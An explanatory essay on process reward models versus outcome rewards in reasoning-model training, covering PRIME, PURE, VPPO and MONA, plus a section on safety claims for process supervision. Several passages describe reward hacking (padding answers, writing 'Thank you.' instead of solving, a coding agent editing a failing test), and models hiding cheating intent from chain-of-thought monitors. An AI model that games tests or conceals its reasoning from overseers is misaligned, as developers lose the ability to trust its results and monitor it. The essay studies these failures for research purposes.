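DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1. According to Feng and colleagues, its technical report describes no significant gain on complex reasoning and lists three difficulties: it is unclear what counts as a step, labels are expensive, and the policy can exploit the PRM. These are good reasons not to train a PRM on step labels and then keep it fixed, but they apply less to an implicit PRM, which scores tokens instead of steps and needs only outcome labels. Reward hacking is still a risk, but outcome labels are cheap enough to keep retraining the PRM as the policy changes.

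### PRIME's training loop

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built the PRIME method around this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned language model, so every token's reward is zero at first. Each round has five stages.

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. A program checks the answers. A maths answer scores 1 or 0, and code scores the share of tests it passes. Prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard are dropped.
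3. The implicit PRM trains on the remaining answers with the cross-entropy loss, using these scores as labels.
4. The token rewards and the outcome rewards are turned into separate returns, which are then added.
5. The policy trains on the result with PPO's loss.

Let $r_\phi(y_s^i)$ be the reward of token $s$ in answer $i$, $b^i$ the average token reward of the other answers, $R^i$ the outcome reward and $K$ the number of answers per prompt. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the advantage of token $t$ is

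$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - b^i\right] + R^i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R^j.$$

Suppose there are only two solutions to the pencil problem, each line is one action and $\gamma = 1$. The made-up rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the correct solution and 0.2, −0.6 and −0.1 for the wrong one. The advantages are then +2.1, +1.73 and +1.27 for the correct solution and −2.1, −2.1 and −1.3 for the wrong one. The valid first line of the wrong solution gets the same penalty as the error that follows it, because each line's return includes everything after it. As in GRPO, this penalty cancels only because the correct solution shares that first line, which gets +2.1 there.

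### PRIME's gains

Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared PRIME with the same algorithm using only outcome rewards. The figures below are average accuracies on five maths and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
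| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

The abstract's improvement of 15.1 points compares the last row with the first, so it includes the gains that training on final answers would have achieved anyway. After 240 steps, PRIME led the outcome reward by 4.1 points, about a third of its total gain by then. The average barely changed between steps 80 and 160 and then jumped by 4.5 points, so a comparison at one checkpoint is uncertain. The lead is more credible because PRIME was also ahead in two further experiments, by 3.7 points in a run of 800 steps and by about 4.4 points when both methods sampled 16 answers per prompt.

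PRIME also needed 40% as many steps to reach the same reward on the training problems. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer (the paper's text gives 24%), so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

Retraining the PRM was essential. Cui and colleagues trained another implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 additional examples. When they kept it frozen, it distinguished the policy's right answers from its wrong ones well at first, then steadily worse as the policy's outputs moved away from the PRM's training data. PRMs that they updated every round got better at this. Updating the pretrained PRM also led to a better policy than freezing it, but the best policy came from a PRM that started as a copy of the policy and was trained only on the policy's own answers. The researchers think this works because the PRM never has to score text from unfamiliar models.

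### How much of the gain comes from steps

Another of Cui and colleagues' experiments suggests that the step scores were not what helped. They used the implicit PRM in two ways, without discounting. Let $q_t$ be the prefix score, as before, and $T$ the last token. Used as a baseline, the PRM gives token $t$ the advantage $R - q_{t-1}$. Used as a reward, it gives

$$R + \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s) = R + q_T - q_{t-1}.$$

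The two expressions differ only by $q_T$, the PRM's score for the whole answer, which is the same for every token. Both contain the same prefix scores, but the second version did much better. So in this experiment, the gain came from adding a learned score for the whole answer to the checked score.

One possible reason that a learned score helps even when the true outcome is known is that it is graded, so it can favour one correct answer over another. The experiment doesn't prove that prefix scores are useless, because the log-ratio isn't on the same scale as a reward of 0 or 1. This makes $q_{t-1}$ a poor baseline however well it ranks prefixes.

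*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) suggests why the prefix scores might be weak. The implicit PRM learns to match the label of a complete answer, but PRIME also uses its scores for unfinished answers, and the loss does not directly constrain those scores. The paper proposes training on prefix values instead.

On the five maths benchmarks alone, PRIME's final model averages 48.9%. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.3%, only 0.6 points lower, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just final answers. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, training on final answers reached only 42.4% on these benchmarks, but it ran for fewer steps and started from a fine-tuned model that was weaker than the original. The starting point, data and training length therefore made a bigger difference than PRIME's token rewards.

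Wu and colleagues' baselines are closer to a replication, and there PRIME beat the outcome reward in only two of four comparisons.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents by training the implicit PRM on pairs of complete attempts at the same task, with the previous policy as the reference model. The paper says PRIME works only for tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, which seems too strict, since Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome for code.

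### Sums, minimums and padding

Cheng and colleagues examined whether reward hacking comes from how training combines step scores. Best-of-N selection with a PRM often ranks answers by their lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards that follow a step. When the PRM scores validity, a model can therefore earn more reward by padding its answer with unnecessary valid steps.

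The rewards below are invented, with negative values for wrong steps.

| Solution | Step rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three valid steps and the right answer | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Five safe remarks, then two wrong steps | 0.7 five times, −0.8, −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Five safe remarks and no solution | 0.7 five times | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one if step rewards are summed, but clearly lower if only the minimum counts. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, therefore defines the return of step $t$ as the lowest reward from that step onwards, or zero if the worst step has already passed. In the second row, the five remarks and the first wrong step each get a return of −0.8, and the last step gets 0.

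To do this without changing the training algorithm, PURE replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. Low rewards get most of the weight, much as high error probabilities do in softmax-weighted pooling. At the temperature used in the experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, the total is 0.54 for the correct solution and −0.80 for the padded wrong one, close to the exact minimums.

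As the third row shows, a response that doesn't attempt a solution has no wrong step, so it gets the highest score under both rules. Taking the minimum therefore only partly fixes validity scores, whereas advantages don't reward padding.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, so PURE relies on human step labels, but its comparisons of ways to combine and mix rewards are still useful here. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write reflections on the problem instead of solving it. With the minimum step reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started to write "Thank you." or "Happy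 Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

A third kind of reward hacking came from the baseline that training subtracts from the rewards. An alternative baseline penalised answers with many steps, so the policy learned to write each answer as a single long step, which left no separate steps to score.

The main experiments compared process rewards, outcome rewards and a mixture of the two. The mixture used process rewards on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and outcome rewards on only the tenth that had known answers.

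| Model | Before training | Process only | Outcome only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

These are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks. Process rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and the mixture was best with all three models. But with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture's lead over the outcome reward falls from five points to 0.6 without AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. With the other two models, the lead stays above three points without AMC23, although two of the five benchmarks are small and each figure comes from the best checkpoint saved during training.

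The process and mixed versions took about 30% as many steps as the outcome version to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500. That figure doesn't include the compute used to train and run the PRM, or the work of collecting the human labels it was trained on.

Checking final answers against known ones gave the policy only partial protection from the PRM's errors. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365, over the course of just five updates. It had begun to write long, repetitive answers that ended correctly. The answer checker accepted them, and the PRM didn't penalize them because its training data contained nothing similar.

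### Rewarding a failed solution up to its first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed solution, the task ProcessBench measures. Its method, VPPO, then gives partial credit to the steps before the error. Training doesn't use fine differences between step scores, so the policy can't exploit them.

Of 3,000 failed solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these correct openings made up 34% of the solution. In another test, the model continued the openings of its failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems, 32 times each. On eight of the 30 problems, it had failed in all of its first 32 attempts but succeeded from at least one of these openings.

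Some of those successes may come from the extra attempts rather than the openings. With 32 openings and 32 continuations of each, a problem gets up to 1,024 more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of at least one success in 1,024.

VPPO gives every token of a correct solution a raw advantage of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error get $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, and the rest get 0. It then averages these values over each solution and subtracts the mean of those averages from every token's value. For stronger models, it also raises any negative advantage before the first error to zero.

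With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct and a wrong pencil solution, each with three lines of equal length, have averages of 1 and $0.5/3 = 0.167$. The mean of the two is 0.583.

| Line | Outcome reward: correct / wrong | VPPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (valid in both) | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.42 / 0 |
| 2 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.42 / −0.58 |
| 3 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.42 / −0.58 |

The outcome reward's two updates to the shared first line cancel, while VPPO's update makes that line more likely. If the failed solution had a different valid opening, the outcome reward would make that opening less likely, and VPPO would not update it. Liu and colleagues argue that this preserves more solution strategies.

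This scheme doesn't reward padding the way summed rewards do, because a failed solution gets partial credit of $\alpha$ however many valid steps it contains. But it depends on the PRM locating the error correctly. If the PRM places the error too late, invalid steps get credit, and the ProcessBench results suggest that PRMs trained without step judgements would often make such mistakes on hard problems.

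Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They report that VPPO consistently beats outcome rewards and earlier methods that used a fixed PRM, in single attempts and in the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. Those earlier methods combined the step scores into a single reward for the whole solution, so a solution's correct opening got the same credit as its later errors.

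The theoretical result for VPPO seems to contradict the sceptics. It concerns a tree of possible solutions with $H$ steps, in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a near-optimal policy takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples with outcome rewards and at most on the order of $H$ with VPPO's rewards.

In the earlier example with ten two-way choices, a policy that chooses at random needs about a thousand attempts to succeed once, and until then every outcome is the same. If a perfect detector reports the first wrong choice, the policy can correct one choice at a time, with about two attempts for each. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume a fixed dataset that already covers good solutions, and in this example the coverage coefficient of 1,024 makes their bound very weak. Both theorems can therefore be true. Step information is most valuable when the policy almost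 never succeeds, since outcomes are enough once it succeeds now and then.

When every answer to a problem is wrong, the outcome labels don't help an implicit PRM distinguish better steps from worse ones, and PRIME drops such prompts before training. Useful step scores for these problems have to come from another source, such as easier problems with similar steps, a language model's own judgement or human labels.

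### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison between step and outcome rewards should use the same starting model, prompts and answer checker, and the same budget for sampling and computation, including the computation used by the PRM. In PRIME, updating the PRM took 151 seconds per training step. The outcome-only method could have used that time to sample and train on about a third more answers.

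PRIME's main experiment comes close to this standard. Both runs had the same starting model, answer checker and number of samples per prompt, and Cui and colleagues reported the time per training step, so we can correct for it. PURE's comparison is less controlled. The runs shared their starting models and sampled eight answers per problem, but the process-only run used half the learning rate of the others. It also used human step labels in place of known answers, so the runs differed in the information available as well as in how it was used. VPPO's comparison has the same problem, because its PRM provides information about steps that an outcome-only run lacks. λ-GRPO avoids this problem because it changes only how GRPO credits the same outcomes to steps.

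A test of the value of step credit should also keep the total reward the same and change only its distribution over the tokens. PRIME's comparison with the outcome reward changes both the total and the distribution. Li, Vu and colleagues met this condition by comparing token rewards with the same total given at the last token, and the token rewards did better with all four models.

The positive results are also limited by model size, since the policies trained with PRIME, PURE and VPPO had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading industry models relied mainly on checkable outcomes and had not shown meaningful progress with dense rewards. A gain of about four points on a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that step rewards would improve far larger models, which solve more of their training problems without help.

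## Whether the safety benefits claimed for process supervision survive

Supervising steps was meant to improve both accuracy and safety. The safety benefit depends more on where the step scores come from than on how well they work in training.

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that supervising process is safer than supervising outcomes. A system trained on outcomes learns whatever raises the measured result, including methods its developers would reject if they knew about them. Training on process instead teaches steps that people understand and endorse, and doesn't reward a method just because it works. Stuhlmüller and Byun added that people can supervise the process even when nobody can measure the outcome in time, as with long-range forecasts.

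OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* similarly argued in 2023 that step labels directly reward a chain of reasoning that people endorse, which should also make the reasoning easier to interpret. It argued that outcome supervision, by contrast, can reward a misaligned process.

Both arguments assume that a person judges each step on its merits, whatever happens afterwards. Methods that derive step scores from final results do not use such judgments. They also lose the benefit of process supervision for tasks whose outcomes can't be measured, because they need final results for training.

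### A coding agent that edits the test

Suppose a program that calculates Maya's change in the pencil problem returns 14 euros instead of 12, so a test fails. A coding agent can correct the multiplication or edit the test to expect 14. The outcome reward is 1 if all tests pass at the end.

At this point, the agent has a 40% chance of ending with passing tests. Correcting the program raises the chance to only 85%, because the agent might still break something else, while editing the test raises it to 99%. The table uses invented figures to show how different step rewards would score the two actions.

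| Step reward | Correct the program | Edit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| Correctness, judged by a person | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness, inferred from passing tests | 1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio learned from demonstrations | +0.41 | −1.61 |

Editing the test has a higher advantage because it is more likely to succeed. Exact advantages have the same best policy as the outcome reward, so if cheating is the surest way to pass, it is the best policy under both. With better credit assignment, the agent may even learn to cheat sooner. If a run of 50 actions passes because of one edit, an outcome reward reinforces all 50 actions equally, while the advantages mainly reinforce the edit.

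When an agent makes an edit that cheats to pass the tests, a correctness score helps only if someone judges the edit itself and counts cheating as an error. Otherwise the edit can seem correct, because it does exactly what the agent intended. Under the weakest-link premise, passing the tests implies that every step was correct, so the edit gets the highest score.

If developers ran a protected copy of the original test at the end, editing the test would no longer help. But this fix improves the outcome measure, so it would benefit plain outcome training just as much.

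Success is a worse substitute for human approval in coding than in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Coding agents have more opportunities to succeed by unacceptable means. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models subverted tests in coding tasks. The problem is therefore harder to see in mathematics, but the safety argument matters more in coding.

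### Whether step scores make reasoning easier to inspect

Step scores still give developers more to inspect than a single score per output. If the estimated chance of success jumps from 0.40 to 0.99 when the agent edits a file, developers should check that edit. This benefit holds for actions, but for written reasoning it depends on whether the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems with automatic checkers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after.

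Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token $k$, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer that it had given after all $T$ tokens. The score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero when they are equal. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 from the start, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.05 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the second, the score is about 0.25 with natural logarithms.

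Reasoning is sufficient if it leads to a clear answer without the question. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

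The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning. Compared with these, the models trained to reason were about five points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The written reasoning was therefore often useful, but on some tasks it did not improve accuracy.

If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the chance of success stays the same after every reasoning step, so the exact advantage of each step is zero. A developer who saw a row of zeros would have a useful warning. But training on zero advantages doesn't reward the model for making those steps true or complete. A correctness score could be more misleading, because it would give full marks to valid steps the model never used.

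Yu and colleagues did not train with step rewards, so this is an inference from their results. Their main model was also small. For much larger models, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

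OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. It also reports that lower prediction error in the base model and some architecture changes improve what models can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies.

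### What demonstrations preserve

Demonstrations keep some human judgement in the data, because someone chose the examples as acceptable. In the table, the demonstrators corrected the program and didn't edit the test. Fine-tuning on their work raised the probability of correcting the program from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowered the probability of editing the test from 0.05 to 0.01. The log-ratios are +0.41 and −1.61, and they don't depend on whether editing the test would have worked.

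But this protection covers only situations that resemble the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators always succeeded on the first attempt, but the agent has tried three corrections and all have failed. Fine-tuning might leave the probability of editing the test unchanged at 0.20 here, so the edit would get a reward of zero. The reward would then not discourage the edit when the agent has the strongest incentive to make it.

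The demonstrations also don't show why a step was acceptable. Programmers sometimes edit a test for a good reason, such as the test being wrong. If the demonstrations include such edits, the reward model has to learn to distinguish justified edits from unjustified ones using the surrounding text, which may not contain the programmer's reasons. It may also give a low score to a correction that is unusual but acceptable.

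Some demonstration methods also use outcomes. Wu and colleagues, for example, add the policy's correct solutions to the expert examples. If passing tests counted as correct, a run that passed because the policy edited a test would also become a positive example.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that examples can improve reasoning and that the improvement can last through outcome training. They took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model asked to explain each solution as if to a student. They left out the final answers, then trained on outcomes as before.

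| Examples before outcome training | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. Across the 40 original tasks, reasoning that scored well before outcome training also tended to score well afterwards, which helps explain why good initial reasoning matters. However, a model wrote the examples and the researchers used them for fine-tuning, so the experiment does not test human endorsement or a reward learned from demonstrations.

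### Human approval without credit from later results

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method closer to the original safety case. They called it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update for step $t$ depends on all the rewards from that step onwards. MONA uses only

$$r_t + h_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $h_t$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer considers how useful the step seems for the future, but what actually happens later does not change the reward for that step.

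In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the test-writing step when the code passed, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed this incentive by rewarding that step only for the overseer's approval.

An agent trained with MONA would likewise gain nothing from editing Maya's test unless the overseer approved of the edit. It could still learn to exploit an overseer who misjudges single steps, so MONA protects mainly against cheating that takes several steps to succeed. MONA also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn from later success that a strategy the overseer thought useless was good.

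MONA's protection depends on an overseer who judges steps independently of whether they have led to success in the past. A PRM trained on outcomes doesn't provide that independence, even though it scores one step at a time. If its approval is the prefix value, $h_t = V(s_{t+1})$, each update favours the step most likely to lead to success. Editing the test gets 0.99 and correcting the program gets 0.85, so the approval score reintroduces credit from later results and favours editing the test.

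### Keeping graders away from the written reasoning

Even genuine human approval has a drawback when the steps are a model's private reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state that they intend to cheat, for example by writing "Let's hack". Another model can read this and flag it. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

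OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning at the company's most advanced level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under these guidelines automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. A grader that reads the reasoning can reward a change in wording even if the model's behaviour stays the same. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring and isolated test environments during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

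OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the models' reasoning in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Accidental exposure may do less harm than deliberately penalising certain thoughts, as the 2025 experiments did.

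The guideline conflicts with OpenAI's 2023 argument that rewarding endorsed reasoning has a safety benefit. OpenAI's argument was for using training to correct the written steps, but the guideline is meant to preserve those steps as evidence, which training could spoil. The conflict is smaller for agents, because an overseer can reject an edit to a test file without seeing the private reasoning behind it. An overseer can also judge the steps of a worked solution that the model presents as its answer.

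Developers who don't reward the reasoning directly might miss a chance to improve it. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, the model's reasoning improved on both measures without a loss of accuracy. But the sufficiency reward requires a grader to read the reasoning, and the experiment didn't test whether a cheating model would describe its cheating honestly.

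When a PRM scores an agent's private reasoning, the wording of that reasoning can affect the agent's reward, even if the PRM learned only from final results. Exact advantages would not reward the agent for hiding anything, because their total for a given prompt depends only on the final reward, but learned scores can. Suppose a checker catches half of all test edits and marks those runs as failures. The PRM may learn to give "Let's hack" a score of −0.3, because the phrase often comes before a failure, but miss the same edit when the agent makes it without comment. The agent can then gain 0.3 by leaving out the phrase and editing the test anyway.
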